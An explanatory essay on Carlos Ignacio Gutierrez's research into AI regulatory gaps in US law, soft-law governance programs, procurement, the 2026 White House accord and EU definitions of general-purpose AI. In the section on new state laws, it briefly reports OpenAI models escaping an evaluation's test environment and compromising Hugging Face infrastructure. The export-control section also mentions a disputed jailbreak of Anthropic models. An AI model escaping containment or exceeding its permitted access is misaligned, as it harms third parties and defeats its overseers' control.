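# Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez on soft law, general-purpose AI and the EU AI Act

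## Who is Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, and did he find that US law can cope with AI?

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez is a technology policy researcher who studies how governments, companies and non-profits set rules for artificial intelligence (AI). The four main parts of his work are a review of the gaps that AI creates in US law, a database of more than 600 voluntary programs for governing AI, proposals for defining general-purpose AI in the European Union's AI Act, and a taxonomy of the systemic risks that such AI may pose. He wrote much of this work with colleagues, but he wrote the review of US law alone.

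Gutierrez studied finance and political science at the University of Notre Dame and development planning at University College London. He then did a doctorate at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, part of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises governments. RegHorizon's profile lists these degrees, earlier work at RAND, and two AI governance roles at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. He finished the doctorate in 2020 and took up a fellowship in AI governance at Arizona State University's law school. There he worked with the law professor Gary Marchant, and the two discussed voluntary rules for AI on a Carnegie Council podcast in July 2021.

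He then worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. The institute's biography of him now describes that job in the past tense, but the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, still lists the institute as his employer in its expert groups on AI incidents and on AI risk and accountability. His most recent position on record is at Google. An undated SXSW London speaker page gives his title as principal product policy lead for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) and Google Labs.

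Four terms recur throughout his writing. Hard law is legislation and regulation that a government can enforce directly. Soft law is a program that sets substantive expectations but that no government can directly enforce, such as a list of principles, a technical standard or a code of conduct. The pacing problem is that lawmaking tends to move more slowly than the technology it governs. A regulatory gap arises when existing law does not deal adequately with what a technology makes possible. Gutierrez gives the example of in vitro fertilisation, which allowed a child to have one woman as its genetic mother and another as its birth mother. Policymakers then had to work out rights and duties that nobody had previously needed to consider.

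### Fifty gaps

For his doctorate, Gutierrez set out to count these gaps that AI creates in the United States. He chose a systematic review, a method best known from medicine. The researcher first writes a protocol that sets where to search and what counts as relevant, then applies it to everything the search finds. This is meant to stop researchers from picking only the articles that suit a thesis.

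The journal version, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Pushing the Boundaries of U.S. Regulation* (2022), appeared under his full surname, Gutierrez Gaviria. He asked which US regulatory gaps exist because of AI and what patterns they share. He searched four academic databases covering the hard and social sciences and found 5,240 candidate articles. Screening left 241, published between 1976 and February 2018, from which he identified fifty gaps.

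He then sorted the fifty gaps into eight themes adapted from the law professor Ryan Calo's map of AI policy questions. He classified half of the gaps as already existing and half as merely expected by scholars. Most were at the federal and state levels of government. He also separated AI methods, such as machine learning, from AI applications, such as self-driving cars, and found that scholars attributed gaps to applications more often.

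He also sorted the gaps by type, and his main conclusion depends on this sorting. He adapted the scheme from Lyria Bennett-Moses, a legal scholar who writes about how law responds to technological change.

| Type of gap | What goes wrong | Share | Count out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | AI creates behaviour that needs its own government response | 12% | 6 |
| Obsolescence | AI makes a rule irrelevant or unenforceable | 20% | 10 |
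| Targeting | A rule covers AI where this does not serve the rule's purpose, or misses AI where covering it would | 26% | 13 |
| Uncertainty | AI is hard to classify, so it is unclear how a rule applies | 42% | 21 |

Gutierrez explained the types to general readers in an essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The essay, *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, gives an example of each.

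The novel gap concerns medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally validated high-risk devices through randomised controlled trials, which compare patients who get the device with patients who do not. If the device is an algorithm that reads X-rays and keeps learning from each new patient, it will change after its trial, and the FDA may learn little from that trial about the version later in use. Gutierrez's modest remedy is for the FDA to adapt its standards. This fits his definition of a novel gap, which may call for either a new rule or a change to an old one.

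His example of obsolescence is car insurance. Since 1988 California has required insurers to give safe drivers a 20% discount, which rewards people for driving well. The owner of a self-driving car could earn the discount without driving. Insurers would still have to give it, but it would not improve anyone's driving, because premiums don't affect how software drives.

His targeting example is Colorado's drunk-driving law. A drunk person rides home in a fully autonomous car, the car malfunctions and someone dies. Colorado law appears not to distinguish between a human and a machine at the controls, so the passenger may be held responsible for the death as an impaired driver. The law is over-inclusive here because it is meant to keep drunk people from driving, and the passenger was not driving.

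Autonomous weapons illustrate uncertainty. The US Department of Defense defined them in its 2012 directive 3000.09. Some scholars argue that several systems already in the American inventory meet that definition, but the government's official position is that no such weapons exist yet. Gutierrez reports that this lack of clarity has hampered international efforts to control the weapons.

He concluded from the totals that few if any of AI's policy challenges require "an overhaul of government", and that the status quo is "relatively well-suited" to the problems AI brings. He wrote that policymakers can adapt existing regulations to most of them.

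### How much weight the count can bear

That conclusion contains two claims. The first, that AI requires no overhaul of government, is easy to accept and hard to refute, because a legislature could pass a dozen AI statutes without much changing how government is structured. The second, that adapting existing rules can solve most of the problems, is much stronger and more useful, and it could turn out to be wrong.

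Only six of the fifty gaps are novel, but existing law may not be able to handle all of the other 44. For 21 of them, nobody yet knows how the law applies. In the case of autonomous weapons, that uncertainty had lasted between five and ten years when his sample closed. A court or an agency might eventually decide that the old rule covers AI, or that it does not and someone must write a new one. Calling such a gap a matter of clarification amounts to predicting that the old rule will turn out to cover AI.

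One person classified all fifty gaps, so there is no second reader's judgement to compare with his. Each gap is 2% of the total, so if another reader had moved five of the uncertain ones to the novel category, the novel share would have risen from 12% to 22%. The main finding would still hold, because novel gaps would become a majority only if twenty of the other 44 were misclassified, and a careful coder is unlikely to make that many mistakes.

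A much bigger problem is that the count ignores severity. It gives an insurance discount that no longer improves anyone's driving the same weight as the control of autonomous weapons. If 44 gaps are nuisances and one of the remaining six could cause mass casualties, the shares are a poor guide to whether the law is coping.

A background paper for a California State Assembly hearing contrasted the "concrete, common risks" of automated decision systems with the risks of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. It called the frontier risks speculative and remote for the moment, but possibly catastrophic or even existential. The paper raised the question of how legislators should weigh the two kinds of risk, which counting gaps cannot answer. At RAND, where Gutierrez trained, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) later studied the severe risks in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate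 Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They asked 24 US experts which legal measures were most likely to prevent cyberattacks, misuse of bioweapons and loss of human control, using a Delphi study, which gathers expert judgement over successive rounds of questions. They described the effectiveness of the available measures as uncertain.

Gutierrez's sample also covers only the gaps that scholars had written about by February 2018, not all the gaps that existed. Two of the four examples in his Brookings essay concern self-driving cars, which legal academics had been writing about for years. OpenAI released its first GPT model four months after the cutoff, so the 25 or so "expected" gaps are those scholars could foresee before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, had become a subject for law.

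Gutierrez wrote that his finding held "for now" and compared regulating any technology to estimating the rules for an unknown future society. He closed the essay by acknowledging that later methods and applications "may tell a different story". Justicia's post *Can existing laws cope with AI revolution?* (9 July 2020) suggested that the analysis might extend to legal systems outside the United States, at least until some unsuspected application arrived.

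ITIF, a think tank that favours innovation, reached a similar view in *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024). It reviewed concerns ranging from copyright and identity theft to cyberattacks, and concluded that some need an immediate regulatory response but many do not. ITIF was writing well after ChatGPT's release, so the case for restraint does not rest only on a pre-2018 sample.

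The opposing argument is that going gap by gap is the wrong method. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that policymakers were increasingly looking to regulate AI as a technology as well as in its particular applications, and that legal scholarship had offered them little help. If they are right about the scholarship, a review of it was bound to produce a list of applications. Gutierrez's finding that applications cause more gaps than methods may therefore reflect what academics studied as much as where the law was failing.

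### New state laws for frontier developers

Three US states have passed laws for companies that build frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reports that it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, says it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

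These laws count against the claim that adapting existing rules is usually enough. Older law mostly regulates particular uses, such as driving a car, selling a medical device or buying a weapon. A frontier model has no single use, so a state that wanted developers to explain how they guard against catastrophe had no obvious statute to amend. Gutierrez's scheme classes this as a novelty gap, and legislators filled it with new law. They also regulated the model and its maker regardless of the application, which is the reverse of the pattern he found in the literature.

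*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report that offered California a framework for policymaking, drew on modelling and simulations as well as empirical research and history. Studying a harm that has not happened yet requires evidence of that kind, because a review of published articles can identify such a harm only after someone has imagined it and written about it.

Even so, three statutes do not refute a claim about *most* gaps. In an updated count, they might fill one of the six novel gaps or add a seventh. Their duties are also familiar, since governments have long asked banks, airlines or chemical plants to publish safety plans, report accidents and hire auditors. No state had to invent a new way of governing, so the weaker claim, that no overhaul is necessary, still holds.

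The new laws may also have gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the incident to the European Union's AI Office, and contrasts this with recent assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. If those assessments are right, even a law written with AI in mind can develop a regulatory gap within months of taking effect.

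### An old power over a new kind of export

In June 2026 the federal government instead used a power it already had. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, requiring a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. This included transfers to any foreign person anywhere in the world and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

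Commerce did not publish its legal basis. The most likely source is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence, without the usual public notice and comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that Commerce has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular buyers in China. No earlier letter was as broad as this one. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as stretching laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to cover "the mere usage" of a model.

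Whether the law reaches that far depends on what exactly Commerce was controlling, and Rozenshtein considers the possibilities. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, are the best fit because they are plainly technology. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would apply to foreign employees but not to ordinary users. Dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, arguably count as controlled "technology" too, since the regulations define the term as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Controlling those outputs would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them.

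Export controls fit remote access least well. They have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* traces the difficulty to the whole regime's assumption that a controlled item moves from one jurisdiction to another. People abroad can use a model on a server in the United States without the model moving.

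This is a textbook uncertainty gap, Gutierrez's largest type, and arguably a targeting gap as well. Rozenshtein warns that a control on the weights might shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem, which would be over-inclusion. Anthropic maintained that the flaw was a narrow jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) and that it exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models also had, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The government reportedly had no plans to control those models, which is under-inclusion if Anthropic's account is right. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, disputed that account and described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyberweapon operable.

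The controls lasted less than three weeks. Lutnick rescinded them after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and access returned on 1 July. S&P Global (2026) reported that later that month Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

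Read narrowly, the episode is good evidence for Gutierrez's view. Officials faced a risk that nobody was considering in 2018 and used an existing legal power to get the models taken offline the same day. But he was thinking of policymakers who adapt their rules, as the FDA might by rewriting a testing standard. Commerce instead applied an old rule to a single company by private letter, on facts the two sides disputed, and published no standard that other developers could follow.

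Rozenshtein concluded that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Just Security went further, arguing that unless the government will consider broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have no option but to issue more one-off, private directives. On that view, the government improvised because the law had been left unchanged, and its power to act quickly is weak evidence that existing law is well suited to AI.

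## When do voluntary rules for AI work?

After reviewing US law, Gutierrez turned to soft law. At Arizona State University, Marchant had started a project on the past, present and future of soft law for new technologies. The "present" part became a database of soft law programs for AI, which Gutierrez and Marchant introduced in *How soft law is used in AI governance*, an essay for Brookings.

The team ran a scoping review, which maps what exists on a subject, and found 634 programs, the oldest from 2001. To be included, a program had to fit the definition of soft law, address the governance or management of AI methods or applications, and have been published by 31 December 2019.

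They described each program with 14 variables, such as its type, origin and makers. Then they labelled its text using 15 themes and 78 sub-themes, so that someone drafting rules on explainability, for example, could go straight to what others had written. According to *Soft law 2.0*, the project's summary on the OECD's AI policy site, the most common theme was education and the displacement of labour, with 815 excerpts, and the most common sub-theme was general transparency, which appeared in 43% of programs.

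### Who writes the rules

Governments alone made 36% of the programs, the largest share of any group. This surprised both researchers, because people tend to equate soft law with industry regulating itself. Gutierrez's explanation is that governments use soft law to tell organisations what they expect, or to warn them that hard law is coming.

About 54% of the programs came from the United States, Europe or international bodies, and about 90% dated from 2017 to 2019. Most (79%) were general statements, of which 344 were recommendations or strategies and 158 were principles. Only 60 were standards, and 16 were certification or similar voluntary schemes.

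The American and European programs had very different makers:

| Who made the program | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Government alone | 24% | 51% |
| Private sector alone | 23% | 1% |
| Non-profits alone | 12% | 6% |
| Non-profits with the private sector | 21% | 11% |
| Alliances that include government | 19% | 30% |

Gutierrez attributes this to a difference in philosophy, with Europe favoring precaution and the United States being more hands-off. That is plausible, but the table may exaggerate the difference. The European percentages are consistent with a total of only 70 programs, in which case the private sector's 1% would be a single program. The Brookings essay also lists the United Kingdom separately from Europe. If the database lists other European countries separately too, its "Europe" category may consist mostly of continent-wide public bodies and include few companies.

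The transatlantic difference also leads to an objection about democratic legitimacy, which the two researchers discussed in their Carnegie Council podcast. The English transcript is on the council's Spanish site as *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021). Marchant said that anyone in Europe who suggests letting industry govern AI is told that this "goes against democratic legitimacy". He replied that Europe itself uses soft law heavily and that critics mistake industry self-regulation for all of soft law. He pointed to the codes of conduct in the draft AI Act. The EU later attached a voluntary code of practice to the final law.

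This is a better answer to the claim that Europe rejects soft law than to the worry about legitimacy. A ministry that issues guidelines also bypasses the legislature, although voters can at least remove the government. Marchant made a better case for soft law's legitimacy when he described how standards bodies had opened up. Anyone could join the IEEE group working on a standard for AI governance, and once the pandemic moved its meetings online, philosophy students could take part alongside AI experts from large companies.

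### What stands behind a promise

Governments cannot fine organisations for ignoring soft law, so Gutierrez looked for other mechanisms that might make organisations keep their commitments. He found a publicly disclosed mechanism for implementation or enforcement in only about 200 of the programs (31%). *Transitioning From Ideas to Action* (Gutierrez, 2021) examines the range of these mechanisms.

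The project sorts mechanisms on a grid, as levers or roles and as internal or external. A lever is an action that puts a program into effect, and a role is a person or group that carries out such actions. Internal mechanisms use the organisation's own resources, while external ones involve independent third parties.

| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Lever | The company trains its staff to apply its AI principles | An independent firm verifies that the company follows them |
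| Role | A "champion" inside the company takes charge of the issue | A committee of outsiders advises or supervises |

Other levers include written procedures, indicators, a dedicated budget and pressure on suppliers. Other roles include a specialist unit and a commitment from top executives, whose support Marchant considers important to a program's success. The distinction between levers and roles is loose, since the Brookings essay counts committees as levers while the OECD summary counts them as roles. The grid is most useful as a checklist for people designing a program.

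Critics call principles without follow-through "ethics-washing", and Marchant did not dispute the charge. He said companies had earned the public's distrust, citing Boeing, Theranos, Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal and Google's firing of some of its ethicists. He thought a company could no longer satisfy people just by publishing its principles. Gutierrez responded by offering the grid as a practical way to build programs that outsiders would not dismiss as ten ideas somebody might or might not use.

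But a mechanism can also exist only for show, as when a company appoints a champion and gives that person no power. The database records whether an organisation disclosed a mechanism, not whether it worked, and Marchant acknowledged that the mechanisms are not all equally effective. The 31% may therefore overstate how many programs have effective mechanisms. It may also understate the number, because Gutierrez's team saw only public documents and some organisations may not have published their mechanisms.

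The sample has other limits. The team focused mainly on English-language programs and used Google Translate for the others they found. Each program counts once, so the OECD's AI principles, which 42 countries had adopted by 2021, count the same as one company's code. The collection ends almost three years before ChatGPT's release. Gutierrez said in mid-2021 that he would not be surprised if another 200 programs had appeared since the cutoff.

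### Three reasons to comply

The database cannot show which programs worked, so the evidence for that comes from older technologies. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) draws on case studies from environmental technology, nanotechnology, information technology and the life sciences. Marchant said the record was mixed, with some successes and many failures. Gutierrez told the podcast that the successful programs had relied on one of three incentives.

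One reason organisations follow voluntary rules is the threat of hard law. A government publishes its expectations, and organisations think legislation will come if they don't meet them. Gutierrez's AI example is self-driving vehicles, for which 14 or 15 countries had issued guidelines on development, testing and launch.

Another incentive is the wish to avoid hard law, which leads an industry to write its own rules first. Video-game publishers, for example, created the Entertainment Software Rating Board to label games so that Congress would not impose its own labels. Both incentives are weak if companies are sure that the legislature won't act.

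The third incentive is self-interest, because following the rules can improve an organisation's reputation or give it some protection against lawsuits. Third parties can strengthen this incentive when they control something the organisation needs. Marchant's best example is stem cell research, where leading journals require authors to follow agreed standards. In nanotechnology, insurers attached conditions to liability cover while regulators were still working out definitions and test methods.

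Marchant also identified a limit of voluntary rules in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), an essay for the Carnegie Council. Guidelines work better when every company has a reason to follow them, but AI may require companies to accept guidelines that hurt their profits, such as not deploying ways to manipulate people. I expect voluntary rules to be weakest in those cases, unless someone else can penalize companies for ignoring them.

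The two researchers propose "Soft Law 2.0" as a remedy, in which the people drafting a program decide at the start why anyone would comply and which mechanisms will show compliance. Marchant and Gutierrez (2023) later used the name as the title of a law journal article and described the approach as agile and effective in the subtitle. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021), introducing a special issue on AI soft law, urged organisations not to spend resources on initiatives that nobody intends to enforce or implement.

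One objection to soft law is that companies use it to delay regulation. The ethicist Wendell Wallach asked on the podcast whether industry might use soft law, or the illusion of it, to thwart effective rules. Marchant answered "absolutely" and said this had happened with earlier technologies as well as with AI. When the host asked Gutierrez whether hard law might fall behind, he replied that it was missing because legislators, the executive and outside interests all have to agree, which makes it very hard to pass.

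Gutierrez's reply explains why soft law fills the gap, but the industry is one of those outside interests, and it may be less willing to agree to a law once it can point to a voluntary program. The researchers themselves say the game-rating board succeeded partly because it kept Congress from regulating. That was good governance if the labels did what a law would have done, and only a successful delay if they didn't.

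The British Institute of International and Comparative Law's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to voluntary EU ethics guidelines from 2019. By contrast, Marchant recalled discussions about nanotechnology 15 years earlier in which some people insisted that only hard law would do. In 2021 the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

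The Charles Koch Foundation, which supports free-market causes, funded the university's project. Two contributors to the special issue, both from the Charles Koch Institute, proposed hard law for the government's use of facial recognition and soft law for commercial uses. These ties are relevant to the project's optimism about voluntary rules. The finding that about two-thirds of programs disclose no mechanism is harder to attribute to the funder's outlook, because it is inconvenient for anyone who wants industry to regulate itself.

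### Governments as customers

A government that cannot pass a law can still decide what to buy. Gutierrez explored this in *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent*, which he wrote alone and published in The Regulatory Review in July 2022. He found the word "procurement" in 44 of the 634 programs and compiled 86 relevant statements. Governments alone made 48% of the statements, and they made another 40% jointly with other organisations.

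He classified the statements by audience and purpose. About 72% addressed people within the issuing body's sphere of influence, 22% addressed outsiders and 6% addressed both. The most common purpose, at 66%, was to improve the buying process. British guidance written with the World Economic Forum, for example, told agencies to keep testing an AI tool over its lifespan and to avoid being locked in to one vendor. Thirty percent of statements called for new or better soft law, 27% sought to protect rights and 17% sought to speed up the technology's development. A statement could have two purposes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

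Gutierrez concluded that governments, as large customers, can give firms a reason to use AI responsibly. His data show interest in the idea, but not whether it works. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes two relevant cases.

The US standards agency NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014. Two years later, federal officials reorganised agencies' annual security audits to match it. In 2017 an executive order and a budget-office memo gave agencies 90 days to report on how they were implementing the framework, and those that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Contractors had to follow the framework too, and much of the private sector adopted it. Several states, including Ohio and Utah, then gave companies that followed such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

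The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, by contrast, began in 2012 as voluntary principles that the administration hoped to turn into law, but a 2015 draft bill found no sponsor in Congress. Liu attributes the failure to the government's lack of purchasing power, since it wasn't Facebook's customer. These two cases aren't proof, but they suggest that NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework could gain a lot if agencies made it a condition of their contracts.

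### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord is soft law because it creates no new legal requirements, and it is a good test for the grid. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers.

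Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.

The last layer is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all the other layers. I would call it an internal role, because directors are part of the company and Gutierrez reserves "external" for third parties. On that reading, the accord has no outside committee to supervise the companies. Even so, with mechanisms in three of the four cells, the accord is better equipped than most of the programs in the database.

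The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force agreed some with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every December deadline before its auditor had examined anything.

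The incentives look weaker than the mechanisms. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but Trump has resisted new AI safety rules and told reporters that companies should police themselves, which greatly weakens the threat of federal legislation. His task force still warned in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Companies have reason to take the warning seriously after June's export controls on Anthropic, though a draft bill would give them a clearer idea of what to avoid.

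Companies' wish to avoid hard law depends on how the politics develop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as formalising self-regulation after an alarming run of safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. If Washington comes to share Sacks's view, the companies will have little federal legislation to avoid, although the new state laws will still bind them.

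Self-interest is probably the strongest of the three. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Companies this large can earn some of that confidence cheaply by hiring an auditor. Marchant's warning about profits will matter when an auditor finds a serious problem just before a release and a competitor is ready to launch.

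### Can a regulator enforce a voluntary promise?

In 2021 Marchant mentioned one way a voluntary promise can acquire legal force. If a company publicly commits to something and doesn't follow through, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can treat this as a deceptive business practice, even when no law required the promise.

The accord gives the agency some promises to check. The agency could easily pursue a company that announced an auditor it had never hired. A broken promise about the board meeting would be harder to prove, because companies promised only to "aim" for it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force, so the same official has a role in both the voluntary program and its most likely means of enforcement.

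In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices.

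This supports part of Marchant's point, because the agency evidently thinks that its general powers cover the safety practices of AI developers. It doesn't yet show that the FTC can make a company keep a voluntary promise. An investigation doesn't establish a violation, and a practice can be unfair without breaking any promise. The investigation also began in the summer, before the companies signed the accord, so it can't have started as an attempt to enforce the accord. The real test would be whether the FTC could win a case by using a company's own safety pledge against it. Even then, other companies might respond with vaguer pledges.

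## How should the law tell general-purpose AI from other AI?

After studying voluntary rules, Gutierrez turned to hard law. At the Future of Life Institute, he and his colleagues tried to fix one definition in the EU AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021. The Act divides AI systems into four levels of risk. According to the Commission's *AI Act* page, banned practices include social scoring, high-risk uses include software that sorts CVs, and most AI systems pose limited or no risk.

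The draft tied a system's risk level to its "intended purpose", the use its provider had in mind. That works for a CV sorter but badly for a language model that can sort CVs, write poems and explain a tax form, because its developer may not have had any of those uses in mind. In *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Gutierrez's group warned that responsibility for such a system's safety might fall on nobody, or on a company unable to take it on. This would be a regulatory gap of the kind he had counted in US law.

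From 2021, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, tried to cover general-purpose AI systems by name in its drafts of the AI Act. The drafts described them as systems that perform "generally applicable functions", such as image recognition, speech recognition and translation. This wording also covered fixed-purpose systems, because a tool that recognises images does only that, however many products use it. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, thought it might even cover linear regression, a simple statistical method that fits a line to data.

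### A definition based on tasks

Gutierrez, Anthony Aguirre, Risto Uuk, Claire Boine and Matija Franklin offered a replacement definition in *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They circulated the paper in October 2022 and published a journal version in 2023. All except Franklin, a doctoral student, worked for the Future of Life Institute while writing it, and the institute was also recommending its own changes to the Act.

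Gutierrez and his co-authors found that people had used the term "general-purpose AI" loosely. Some meant machines as able as humans, while others meant a medical simulation or a program that helps patent examiners. They separated four things that "general" could describe. Whether an image classifier, which assigns pictures to categories, counts as general-purpose depends on which of the four the law uses.

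| Dimension | What it covers | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Broad kinds of processing, such as language or vision | Narrow |
| Domain | Sectors of the economy, such as healthcare or education | General |
| Task | Specific pieces of work, such as summarising a text | Narrow |
| Output | Different results, such as essays, images or moves in a game | Probably narrow |

The authors also distinguished capability, which is how well a system does something, from generality, which is how broadly and evenly that capability extends. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is very capable but very narrow. A system that does hundreds of things badly is general but not very capable.

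They chose tasks partly because machine learning researchers already use the term, and partly because a task, such as summarising a text, is more specific than an ability, such as "processing text". The Council's word "functions" was less precise, and the draft Act used it in several senses.

They define a general-purpose AI system as one that can already do "a range of distinct tasks" or can "be adapted to" do them. At least some of those tasks must be ones that its developer did not "intentionally and specifically" train it to do. The training condition mainly separates these systems from fixed-purpose ones. Developers choose a fixed-purpose system's tasks before training it, whereas people choose tasks for a general-purpose system after it is trained. A company therefore can't create a general-purpose system by bundling narrow tools together, because each tool was trained for the job it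 does.

The definition doesn't say how many tasks make "a range". It also requires somebody to establish what the developer trained the system to do. That was easy for GPT-3, a 2020 language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word and that people then adapted to translate and write code. It is harder for current models, which developers deliberately train on coding, mathematics and much else. Those models still do things that nobody trained them to do, but a regulator might need detailed training records to prove it.

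### Two rival definitions

Uuk and colleagues collected several alternatives. Campos and Laurent removed "be adapted to" and "intentionally" from the 2022 definition and added "valuable", so a system must already be able to do a range of valuable tasks. According to Triguero, Molina and colleagues (2023), in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)*, Campos and Laurent thought adaptation left too many degrees of freedom. Their example was BERT, an early language model from Google. Once someone has fine-tuned BERT to translate, it can't easily do anything else, so it poses little risk.

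Removing adaptation makes the definition easier to apply, because a regulator can test the system as it is. But the definition could then miss a model that becomes dangerous after a few hours of fine-tuning. The word "valuable" is also awkward, because some of the tasks regulators worry about most, such as planning a cyberattack, are valuable only to criminals.

Moës wanted a numerical threshold instead. The EU would run a standard set of tests, and any system scoring above a fixed percentage would count as general-purpose. Until those tests existed, a system would qualify if people could reasonably foresee it doing perhaps ten or more tasks from an official list without substantial modification. This approach doesn't depend on what the developer meant to train, and it is much easier to enforce than the 2022 definition if the EU can write a good test and keep it up to date.

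### Four tests for generality

A survey of European start-ups suggests why the law needed clearer criteria. Uuk and colleagues report that 45% of the firms said their systems were general-purpose under the EU's draft definition and 13% were unsure. The unsure firms had read the definition, which was about to impose duties on them. The 45% figure doesn't prove that the definition was too broad, because some of those firms may have been building on general models.

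Uuk and colleagues considered four ways to decide whether a system is general-purpose. They wanted a practical method that would work for different kinds of AI and keep working as the technology changed.

**Quantity** means counting the distinct tasks a system can do. This is simple once there is a list of tasks, but the count depends on the list. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks, while O*NET, a US database of occupations, has about 19,500. O*NET treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks, but it also groups work into only 300 broader activities. Someone would also have to keep adding new tasks to the list.

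The **performance** approach measures how well a system does the tasks. This excludes systems that can attempt anything but do it badly, such as a crude autocomplete program that could in theory finish a complex report. Developers already publish benchmark scores, so much of the data exists. But regulators would have to agree on what counts as satisfactory for each task, and benchmarks can measure the wrong thing.

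An **adaptability** test measures how easily a system learns a new task, for example from a few examples in a prompt. It applies to images and robotics as well as language, although not every general-purpose system learns this way. It can also reveal a general model inside a product with a narrow purpose. The makers of the game AI Dungeon customised GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but users found prompts that let them use its other abilities.

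One approach is to look for **emergence**, meaning abilities that appear only when developers make a system larger or train it for longer. Emergence is a good sign of generality, because developers can't limit a system to fixed tasks if they don't know what it can do. But nobody can reliably predict it, and researchers had seen it mostly in language models. Uuk and colleagues accepted that a system might be general-purpose without showing emergent abilities.

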